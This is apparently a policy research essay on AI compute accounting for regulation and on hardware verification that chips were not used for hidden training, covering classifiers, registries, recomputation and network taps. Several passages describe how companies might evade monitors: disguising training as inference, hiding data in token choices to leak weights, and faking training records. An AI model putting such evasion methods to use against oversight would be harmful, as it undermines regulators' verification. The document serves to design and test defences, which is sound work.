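In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue for a much broader count than any of these laws requires. Their first principle is that a developer should count all the compute it spends in developing the final system, including on dataset creation, teacher models and discarded branches of training. Narrow rules let a company make an expensive project look cheap. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of its R1 model. The widely quoted budget of about $6 million for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

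When Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote their paper, they could cite the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting the compute used to train teacher models. The final guidelines exclude that compute. This makes them easier to apply, since a provider may know little about how someone else trained a teacher. That reason for the exclusion is much weaker when a company distils its own model, because it has the teacher's training records.

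Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt the compute behind free, openly available resources, since anyone can start from those. But a company could openly release a half-finished model, then continue training it and restart the count from zero. To prevent this, regulators might still count the compute behind anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

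The exception most relevant to maintenance covers work that a company does only to reduce risks to society and that doesn't make the model more capable. It is meant to avoid discouraging safety work. A company would have to justify each exemption in an itemised, auditable report. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests would normally qualify. The security update from the earlier example would not, because it also made the model better at programming. The developer would have to count all of the update's compute, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for three weeks on 5,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

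Erben and colleagues advise against exempting techniques from the compute total just because they are meant for safety. They argue that these techniques can also add capabilities, so exempting them would make the total a less useful sign of what a model can do. This is a good reason to count safety work when the total is used only to decide which models to examine, but it is less persuasive if passing the threshold stops a company from making repairs.

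Counting everything upstream also makes the totals harder to add up. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and three students with 2 × 10^25 each. If every student's total includes the teacher, the three totals add up to 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The company used only 2.6 × 10^26, ignoring the compute needed to generate the teacher's answers. The larger figure is reasonable if a regulator wants to know how much each student depends on earlier training, but an account of how the company used its chips has to count the teacher only once.

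### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues wrote their study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They want the compute total to help identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

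By default, they count all computation that contributes directly to changing the final model's weights. In doubtful cases, they ask whether the computation updates those weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If it does either, they count it.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move by searching possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They count the search because it depended on the model's ability at that moment. Rollouts in reinforcement learning would count for the same reason.

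They would exclude synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models, because they see generating it as closer to building a dataset than to training a particular model. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the Act, whose recital lists synthetic data generation as compute to count. The exclusion would also make it easier to stockpile training data, because the compute used to generate it would not count toward any model's total.

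| Work before or after release | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts for the model's own training | Count, including discarded ones | Count | Count |
| Reusable synthetic data that stays private | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Abandoned experiments | Do not count if they only taught researchers something | Do not count | Count |
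| Safety training that changes weights | Counts | Counts | Exempt if it adds no capability |

To keep the paperwork manageable, Erben and colleagues also propose letting a developer leave small operations out of its detailed records if together they used less than 20% of the total training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They chose 20% because the two usual ways of estimating compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, or about 1.2 after combining the two estimates. Missing a fifth of the total matters little for an order-of-magnitude threshold, but it would matter a great deal in deciding whether a series of updates had produced a successor.

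Erben and colleagues don't count the extra inference compute used to improve a released model's answers, for example through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, because it is downstream of the developer's training. They do count it when the same methods are part of training, as with AlphaGo Zero. A company could therefore release software that lets an existing model solve much harder problems without raising the model's compute total. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its capabilities.

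Erben and colleagues say that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to distinguish new models from modified ones, a problem their study does not resolve. They also expect each definition to encourage designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. A company that trains a model continuously has no single run to report in advance, so they suggest that it notify the regulator when it commits to a training schedule that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. This would give the regulator early warning but would not show when the model had become a different one.

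### Seventeen small updates

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, releases it, and then uses 10^25 FLOP to post-train it every month. Each update adds 2% of the original compute. The Commission's one-third rule does not apply to a developer's own updates, but applying it hypothetically gives a convenient threshold for comparing ways to count.

One third of the original compute is about 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP, and no single update comes close to that threshold. After sixteen months the updates total 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still below it, and the seventeenth update raises the total to 1.7 × 10^26, which is above it. Whether the updated model counts as new therefore depends on which updates the regulator adds together.

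| What the regulator adds up | Highest total reached | When it passes one third |
|---|---|---|
| Each update separately | 10^25 FLOP (2%) | Never |
| Updates in the past 12 months | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (24%) | Never |
| Updates in the past 24 months | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP (48%) | Seventeenth update |
| All updates since release | No upper limit | Seventeenth update |

Counting each update separately is simple, and earlier work never pushes a routine patch over the threshold for review. But a company can stay under the threshold by releasing its work in smaller pieces.

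A rolling window limits the pace of change, so it would suit a regulator that accepts gradual improvement and worries mainly about sudden jumps. With a 12-month window, the developer could add almost 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP every month without crossing the threshold. After three years, it would have used about as much compute on updates as on the original model.

Lifetime counting prevents this, but old models eventually pass the threshold even if every update was a repair. If the developer made only one security update a month, each the size of the one in the earlier example, the forty-sixth would make the model count as new. An exemption for pure safety work would help with some repairs, but not with these security updates.

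The regulator must also decide what happens after the seventeenth update. If it reviews the model and makes the new total of 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP the baseline, the developer can make 22 more updates before the 23rd triggers another review. Later intervals are longer still, because the threshold is a third of a growing total. If the regulator instead keeps the original baseline and restarts only the count of updates, a review is triggered every seventeen months. Larger models can go longer before their first review. If the original had taken 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same monthly updates would take almost fourteen years to reach a third of it.

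The figure of seventeen updates is itself uncertain. If the developer's estimate of the original training compute could be off by 30% in either direction, the update that crosses the threshold could be anywhere from the twelfth to the twenty-second. Whether rollouts are counted matters more. If the monthly 10^25 FLOP covers only the steps that change the weights, and the developer trains on one rollout in ten, adding the compute used to generate all the rollouts brings each update to about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The fourth update would then cross the threshold.

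For a restriction on successors, lifetime counting from a fixed baseline is the safest of these options, provided that crossing the threshold triggers a capability test and doesn't automatically make the model a successor. The regulator can use compute to judge when a model has received enough work to be tested again. But it would also need some tests before the seventeenth month, because a small update may change a model more than a large one, and the 2% update described above greatly improved a small model's mathematics.

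### Two precedents for defining something new

American air pollution regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Under a programme called New Source Review, older power stations and factories do not have to meet the standards for new ones until their owners modify them. The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change", or change in how a plant operates, that increases its emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", and then had to decide which projects were routine.

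The US Environmental Protection Agency decided case by case whether work on a plant was routine maintenance, considering the project's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. In *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990), a federal appeals court agreed with the agency that replacing major components to extend the life of an old coal plant was not routine. This approach took the owner's purpose into account, but companies could not be sure in advance which projects needed a permit.

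In 2003 the EPA adopted a rule that treated replacing equipment with a functional equivalent as routine if the work cost no more than 20% of the replacement value of the whole unit and left the unit's basic design unchanged. The limit applied to each replacement activity, and critics objected that an owner could rebuild most of a plant in stages. Counting AI updates one at a time has the same weakness.

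A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *New York v. EPA* (2006) for a different reason. Congress had written "any physical change", and the court held that the agency could not exempt changes that raised emissions just because they cost less than the 20% threshold. Similarly, if an AI statute restricts any work that makes a model more capable, a regulator may not be able to exempt updates below a certain amount of compute, so legislators who want such an exemption should write it into the statute. The EPA's threshold also measured the cost of the work rather than its effect on emissions, which was what the law regulated. A FLOP threshold for updates has the same problem, because it measures the compute used rather than the change in capability.

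The SALT II arms control treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force, allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile. Both could still modernise their existing missiles, so the treaty defined a "new type". An existing missile counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the useful weight it could carry towards a target) changed by more than 5%. It also counted as new if the number of stages changed, or if it switched between liquid and solid fuel.

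Changes were measured against missiles that each side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979, so a country could not get around the limit through a series of smaller changes. If a 5% limit on training compute also used a fixed baseline, the model in the example would exceed it at its third monthly update. The negotiators also used several measurements, which made it harder to evade the rule by building a substantially different missile and keeping one number almost constant. An AI rule could similarly combine compute with the model's size and its scores on an agreed set of tests.

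Even so, the two governments disagreed over whether a missile was new. The Soviet Union had already declared the SS-24 as its one permitted new type when it began testing the SS-25 in 1983. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of breaking the limit, arguing that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%. Soviet officials replied that the American figure for the SS-13 was wrong. The treaty set a date for the baseline, but the two sides had no agreed measurement of the SS-13.

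A regulator can avoid part of that dispute by recording the baseline when it first reviews a model. It would need a copy of the weights, an itemised compute total with the calculations behind it, and the results of tests it could repeat later. The compute figure would have to be much more accurate than European law now requires, because a 5% threshold means little if the original total may be wrong by 30%.

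## Telling training from inference by observing the workload

All these counting rules depend on companies accurately reporting what they ran. An inspector who doubts a report could ask for the code and data, but these are trade secrets and may include customers' private information. Workload classification avoids this problem by inferring the type of job from outside signals such as the chips' power use, network traffic and the job's duration.

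### What an observer can see

A large training run has to keep thousands of chips synchronized. Usually, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of the training data. Each group calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on its own piece. The groups then combine their gradients so that every copy receives the same update, and none can start the next step until the exchange is finished. Serving customers requires much less synchronization. One copy of a large model may occupy several chips that exchange data constantly, but separate copies can answer separate requests without waiting for each other.

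| Signal | Large training run | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and duration | Thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months | Many small groups, which the operator can add or remove as demand changes |
| Traffic between chips | Regular exchanges across the whole job | Mostly within the group that holds one copy of the model |
| Power | Rises during calculation and falls during exchanges, about once a second, on all the chips together | Irregular, because the mix of requests keeps changing |
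| Memory | Holds gradients and the running averages that guide each update, as well as the weights | Holds the weights and temporary records of each open conversation |
| Requests | Little traffic with the internet during the run | A stream of requests and replies that follows customers' habits |

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of what cloud providers could infer from signals like these. Providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. They also monitor power and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how busy each chip is. Customers would find it very hard to falsify the billing records. They could change a job to disguise the other signals, but would probably lose some performance.

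Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and inference, but they described what they expected a frontier training run to look like and had not measured one. In the best evidence they could cite, classifiers distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They cautioned that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report its suspicions to a regulator. They therefore suggested that customers declare what they are running, that a classifier check the declarations, and that a person follow up doubtful cases.

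This arrangement works best if the provider and the developer are separate companies. Many leading developers run their own data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to these developers, but a company that monitors itself has a reason to overlook its own violations.

### Four tests from 2026

Researchers have since measured how well classification works with sensors in three places. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply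 to a whole data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a single-chip monitor that needs recordings only of permitted work.

| Study | Hardware | Jobs tested | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips together | 1,404 runs: 867 of training (421 disguised), 352 of inference, 185 of other work | 98.2% accuracy; wrongly flagged 3.1% of non-training work | Average of 95% detected for most unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
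| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 99% detected for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for the fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | 200 five-minute traces each of training and permitted work per test | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute windows missed for the best disguise |
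| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | 62 runs of one small model, 23.4 hours in total | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden training episodes detected |

In all four studies, someone tried to disguise the training. Rahman and Tajdari went furthest. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier detected every disguise it had already seen. The hardest cases to detect came from the last round, when the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings. In both this study and Gargiulo and Kulp's, the hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to part of a model into a stream of ordinary inference.

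The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also reduced training speed by 28–69%. They raised detection in their hardest case to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights. The chip draws less power during this step because the step depends mainly on the speed of memory.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that evaders cannot fully hide the energy used, because training needs about three times as much computation per token as inference. That would help an inspector who knew how many tokens the chips had processed, but a power meter doesn't measure this. A company could use the same energy for inference by processing about three times as many tokens.

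Built-in counters are easy to read, but the company being monitored controls the software that reads them and could report false values or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on chips with tamper-resistant reporting. Inspectors who clamp their own probe to the cable don't have to trust that software, but they need access to the building and to very large numbers of chips.

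A classifier that does well in one laboratory may do badly in another. Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings, made on the same model of chip but at a different sampling rate. The one trained on disguised examples labelled all of the prefill (the stage when a model reads a prompt) as training. The other labelled most of the prefill as inference, but completely missed a training job that shared the chip with inference. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked almost perfectly on types of chip that were not in its training data, as long as the training was not disguised.

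Kimpson's monitor learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it doesn't need examples of every possible disguise. To evade it, a company would have to make hidden training resemble its own declared work. But none of Kimpson's disguises adapted to the monitor, and the method relies on honest recordings. If the company secretly trains a model while the inspector records its "permitted" work, the monitor can learn to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong. The inspector would have to supervise the recordings and then test the monitor with known training jobs. A company that serves dozens of models would also have to declare and record much more than Kimpson did for his single small model.

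No test on real hardware used more than eight chips together. Rahman and Tajdari found that jobs spread over several chips were harder to hide than single-chip jobs. At least 99.6% of the multi-chip jobs were detected, which they attribute partly to traffic between chips. But their nine counters didn't directly measure the fast links that carry most of that traffic. These results are therefore only weak evidence about the network signals that Heim and colleagues expected to be useful in clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

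For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues' method searches for training's roughly once-a-second rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. An ordinary meter would be enough if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power traces.

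### False alarms when training is rare

Accuracy figures can mislead when very few jobs are large training runs. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, 10 of them large training runs, and its classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds of job. It will probably flag all 10 training runs, but it will also flag about 100 of the other 9,990 jobs, so only about one alarm in 11 will be correct. If Rahman and Tajdari's measured error rates held for whole jobs at this provider, there would be about 306 false alarms, and one alarm in 32 would be correct.

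The provider can easily improve these odds by checking job size first. If it can use billing records to rule out 9,800 of the harmless jobs because they used too few chips or ended too soon to be large training runs, only 190 harmless jobs are left for the classifier to judge. At 99% accuracy, it would produce about two false alarms alongside the ten true ones. It might do worse in practice, because large jobs are the most likely to resemble training.

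False alarms also add up over time. A monitor that is wrong in 1% of five-minute windows would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trains anything. Kimpson and colleagues address this by combining the evidence from successive windows and raising an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely without training. In their simulation, 3 of 2,000 sites that did no training set off an alarm within a day. The method also helps detect disguised training. The most effective disguise hid training in most five-minute windows, but the method still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, training the model to the same standard under that disguise took 93% more compute.

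Combining windows works less well if their errors share a cause. A power controller with its own regular cycle could make a site look suspicious every day, so the inspector would first need to learn the site's normal behaviour.

False alarms also add up as more chips are monitored. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is far too little evidence for a reliable rate, and the chip was idle for most of those hours. But a system for a large data centre would need much lower error rates per chip, or a way to combine signals from many chips before calling an inspector.

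Training is common inside a leading AI company, so most alarms there would be correct. But a regulator would learn little from them, since the company trains models openly. The calculation for rare events applies again if a pause forbids most training and the regulator is looking for the few runs that violate it.

### What weakens the signals

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference because generating rollouts can take most of the compute it uses. If the company generates them on separate chips, those chips never calculate a gradient or run a weight update. A power probe would record much the same pattern from those chips as from chips serving customers.

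Network records might help distinguish chips that generate rollouts for training from chips that serve customers, because rollouts go to a grader and a training cluster, and new weights arrive regularly. But internal coding agents and evaluations don't send their output to customers either, and servers also receive new weights when a company updates its product. The four tests concentrated on conventional training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well these methods would classify chips that only generate rollouts.

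*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical enforcement methods, warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Heim and colleagues expected the signals that distinguish the two to change with new algorithms and hardware, even if nobody tried to hide anything. A regulator would therefore need to keep retesting its classifier on current systems.

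Developers can also spread training over several sites, so that each handles only part of the job. A provider that owns all the sites can combine its records, but separate providers would have to share information about their customers. Heim and colleagues think a compute threshold would limit this evasion. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold were slightly above the compute used to train current models, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few companies can supply that much compute.

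Their argument is much weaker for updates to an existing model. The monthly update of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would need only about 9,600 chips for 30 days, at the same speed and 40% utilisation. A developer could rent those from one provider and stay well below a threshold meant for new frontier models.

When several jobs share a cluster, a meter on the building's supply measures their combined power. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main training run was still detectable when its share of the power for AI work fell to 20%. The other jobs in that test were smaller training and fine-tuning runs, each with its own rhythm. If a site has permission for some of those jobs, the inspector must also work out which run caused a signal and how large that run was. This method cannot determine either.

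*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines how much hidden computation of any kind could be consistent with a power trace. According to Kimpson, the limit on hidden computation becomes much tighter if the inspector can also re-run the declared work.

### The operation and its purpose

Even a clear signal doesn't prove that a model was trained. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that were not training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a program that went through every step of training but discarded the update. Each of the three classifiers they tried labelled every one of these workloads as training at least 97% of the time. An honest company might be wrongly flagged for running a large batch of evaluations, though a company with something to hide has no reason to imitate training.

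Even a classifier that never made this mistake could detect only whether weights changed, not whether the work contributed to a successor. It would classify the security update from the earlier example as inference followed by training, and it would do the same if the company were using those rollouts to train a successor.

The classifier's usefulness therefore depends on the rule. If a company has promised to do no training at a site, evidence of training is a good reason to inspect the site. Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. If the company is allowed to train to repair its models, it can declare a training job as a repair, and the power trace will match the declaration whether or not it is honest. The inspector would then need to see the training data and find out what the company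 did with the updated model.

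## Showing that chips were not used for training

The owner of a data centre could also offer evidence that its chips took no part in a prohibited training run, without letting an inspector read its data or code. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. The owner can show that the chips were incapable of a large training run, for example because they had no power or the links between them were too slow, or it can use compute accounting to show that too few chip-hours remain for such a run. Both methods are aimed mainly at large pre-training runs, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater may be a well-funded government. A rule on development would also have to cover post-training and rollouts, which are harder to exclude.

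### Registries and re-run training

Accounting starts with a registry, in which the owner records each job, the chips it used and how long it took. For a training run, the entry needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the work: the code, data, settings and random seeds, along with a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Because these details would be valuable to competitors, the owner can keep them private and give the inspector only a hash of each entry, which would expose any later change. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought registries would take less than a year to set up. But a registry alone doesn't prove that the entries were accurate when the owner made them.

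To test the owner's declaration, the inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on a separate cluster, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The owner needs to be sure that this cluster won't leak the weights, and the inspector needs to be sure that it reports the true result. Ideally, the cluster reveals only whether the declaration was correct.

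Checking a random sample of segments takes less computation than repeating the whole run. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). The computation and storage needed also depend on how often the owner saves a checkpoint. Suppose the earlier three-month run on 100,000 chips trained a model with a trillion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers. With hourly checkpoints, the weights alone would fill about 4.3 petabytes, and repeating 60 segments would take 6 million chip-hours, or almost 3% of the original run. Saving a checkpoint every minute would cut the repeated work to 100,000 chip-hours but increase the storage to about 260 petabytes.

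A successful re-run doesn't prove that the original training happened as declared. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspector must also rule out easier ways to produce a convincing declaration. For example, the owner could submit "training" code that reproduces the checkpoint perfectly by copying finished weights out of a file labelled as data. The owner could also join together segments of different runs, leaving only a few suspicious transitions that a random sample would probably miss.

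The two sides can defend against attacks that depend on carefully ordered data by choosing the starting weights and the data order through a verifiably random process. The inspector can also look for sudden jumps in the weights throughout the run, or test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. In reinforcement learning, the two sides can't randomise the data order in advance, because the model generates its training data during training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the owner generated the data instead, but have no tested way to do this.

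Two papers develop the recomputation step for ordinary commercial uses. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its owner cannot secretly alter, to prove that training protected the privacy of people in the data. The environment recomputes a sample of the training steps, stops the run if the results differ by more than a set tolerance, and issues a certificate with the finished model. These checks have to be infrequent because the environment is much slower than the training chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning and inference into blocks that customers can check independently, so several protected environments can share the work. Checks like these can expose a false record of a job, but they cannot detect a job that the owner never recorded.

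### Recomputing a sample of answers

If a rule does not restrict services to customers, most of the declared work may be inference. An inspector cannot reliably check this by giving the same model the same prompt and looking for the same answer. Chips round numbers, so their results depend on the order in which they add them, which varies with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts at the same prompt, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

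Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to distinguish this harmless variation from the use of a different model or different settings. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling program adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is the noise, and T is the "temperature", which controls how much the noise matters. A random number generator produces the noise from a seed. If the owner uses an agreed seed, the inspector can reproduce the noise exactly, so any remaining differences come from the scores. For each token in the owner's answer, the inspector calculates the gap between its total and the highest total. The gap is zero when both sides would have picked the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens. A different model or setting raises the average gap over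 many tokens.

The method needed only 300 tokens to distinguish honest answers from those of a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. It scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was less accurate on small changes when the honest answers came from two types of chip. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was then hard to detect. An inspector should therefore find out which chips produced each answer.

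The check takes little compute. The inspector already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens together, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one. Testing 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about nine chip-minutes at 40% utilisation. If each test were reliable, this sample would give the inspector a 95% chance of catching an owner who misreported one answer in 1,000. By comparison, a cryptographic method that needs no trusted cluster took about 44 minutes per token for a model with only 7 billion weights.

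The trusted cluster needs the model's weights and customers' conversations, so the privacy problem remains. But the software is further along than most verification tools. Karvonen and colleagues released code that works with vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Customers also have a reason to want such checks. Some companies' versions of the Kimi K2 model were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how they used tools. The LessWrong post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a call for people to work on verification, also identifies a commercial use for proving that a provider ran the model it advertised.

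Hardware trials have begun. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, announces two projects in response. Amodo is building a pilot that combines this recomputation method with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed on H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the safeguards, and publishes the results, including failures. The announcement gives no measurements from either project, so Karvonen's experiments are still the better evidence that the method works.

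Even a perfect result shows only that the declared model produced the text. A rollout is also genuine output from a declared model, so it would pass the same test. The result also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, the inspector still has to do the compute accounting described earlier.

### Recording what enters and leaves

An owner might leave a secret job out of the registry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose making it hard to get the results of such a job out of the building. Their device sits on every data link between the chips and the outside world, hashes the traffic, and sends only the hashes to the inspector. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to send the corresponding data to a trusted facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and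 the declared work.

The device works without a processor that both sides trust, because passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre and give each side its own copy of the signal. The owner can therefore confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the owner hasn't altered them.

An owner could still hide messages in ordinary traffic, perhaps in unused fields of the packets or in the timing between them. The device overwrites those fields with random values that both sides help to generate, and it releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Information hidden in the text that the model produces is harder to block. Since an inspector has to tolerate some rounding differences, the owner has a little freedom to choose between tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this freedom lets the owner hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000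 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the owner controls every answer. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could greatly reduce the problem, and they report that DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in 2026.

The taps would not stop an owner from training a successor and keeping it inside the building. But if the owner used it to answer customers, recomputing a sample of the answers should reveal that they came from a different model. Even together, the two methods would do less against secret experiments, because a result such as "method A worked better than method B" can be sent out in a single bit. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that secret work with very small outputs requires other checks.

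Their simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Existing network equipment can do similar filtering at the higher speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The owner would also have to store the traffic for as long as an inspector might ask for it, and inspectors would need to search the site for hidden radios and other unrecorded connections.

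Taps on the links between chips could observe training more directly. These links carry so much data that a tap recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it would have to take samples or analyse the data immediately. The next step would be to show from this data that a cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues described this as an unsolved problem.

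### What fits into a 5% gap

Suppose that an inspector verifies 95% of the capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster from the opening section. The cluster can supply about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the unaccounted compute is:

3.1 × 10^26 × 0.05 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The gap is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and is about four times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. To bring it below the threshold, the inspector would have to account for almost 97% of the capacity.

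A fixed percentage target allows a larger gap in FLOP as a company buys more chips. Epoch AI's tentative estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 5% of which is 85,000. At the same speed and utilisation, they could supply 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as the whole cluster in the example. Keeping the gap below 10^25 FLOP would mean accounting for 99.8% of the capacity, and estimates of utilisation are far less accurate than that. A regulator should therefore set the largest acceptable gap in FLOP and use it to calculate the percentage each company has to verify.

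How the unaccounted compute is spread across chips and time also matters. Five thousand connected chips that are missing from the accounts for 90 days could do a substantial training run. If the gap is instead three minutes of every hour on all 100,000 chips, pre-training would be much harder, because the chips would have to keep stopping and starting together. Rollouts would still be practical, since each one is a separate task and the chips may already have the right model loaded. An owner can reduce the gap by switching off unused chips, and a power meter can confirm that they are off without anyone classifying a workload.

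### Chips with slow connections to the outside

Limiting the connections between chips avoids the need to estimate utilisation. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. The chips in a pod can work together to serve a large model, but the slow links make it hard to train one across thousands of chips in different pods.

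In ordinary large-scale training, each pod would have to share its gradients with the others after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of 16-bit gradients takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a training step for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, took 6.2 seconds. If a step for the larger model took about as long, the chips would wait for hours after every few seconds of work. Text needs much less capacity. At the speeds reported for Llama 3.1, a 128-chip pod could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this is 0.68 megabits per second, less than 0.1% of the same link's capacity.

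Low-communication training narrows this difference. In DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their changes. In a 2024 experiment, a model with 150 million weights did about as well as with ordinary training when its copies exchanged changes every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than with ordinary training when its copies exchanged changes every 125 steps. Another method compressed gradients by a factor of 117 during fine-tuning without reducing performance.

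Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could combine these methods to make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. The trillion-weight model would then exchange 20 gigabytes every 100 steps. This takes 160 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, while 100 steps take about 10 minutes. If the chips kept calculating during the exchange, the bandwidth limit would hardly slow them down. For Llama 3.1, the same savings would mean that training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as serving text, down from 1.5 million times.

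They therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, which leaves enough room for the text but makes the compressed exchange take about 44 hours. The evidence for the savings comes from small models and fine-tuning, and the two savings may not multiply in a large training run. Even so, another hundredfold reduction in communication would undo most of the limit's effect, so the regulator would have to review the limit as training methods improve.

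A developer could also split the model's layers among the pods, which would then send each other layer outputs instead of gradients. According to Scher and Thiergart, training this way would process only about 12.5 tokens per second at the proposed limit. Even if compression made it 100 times as fast, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama 3.1's training.

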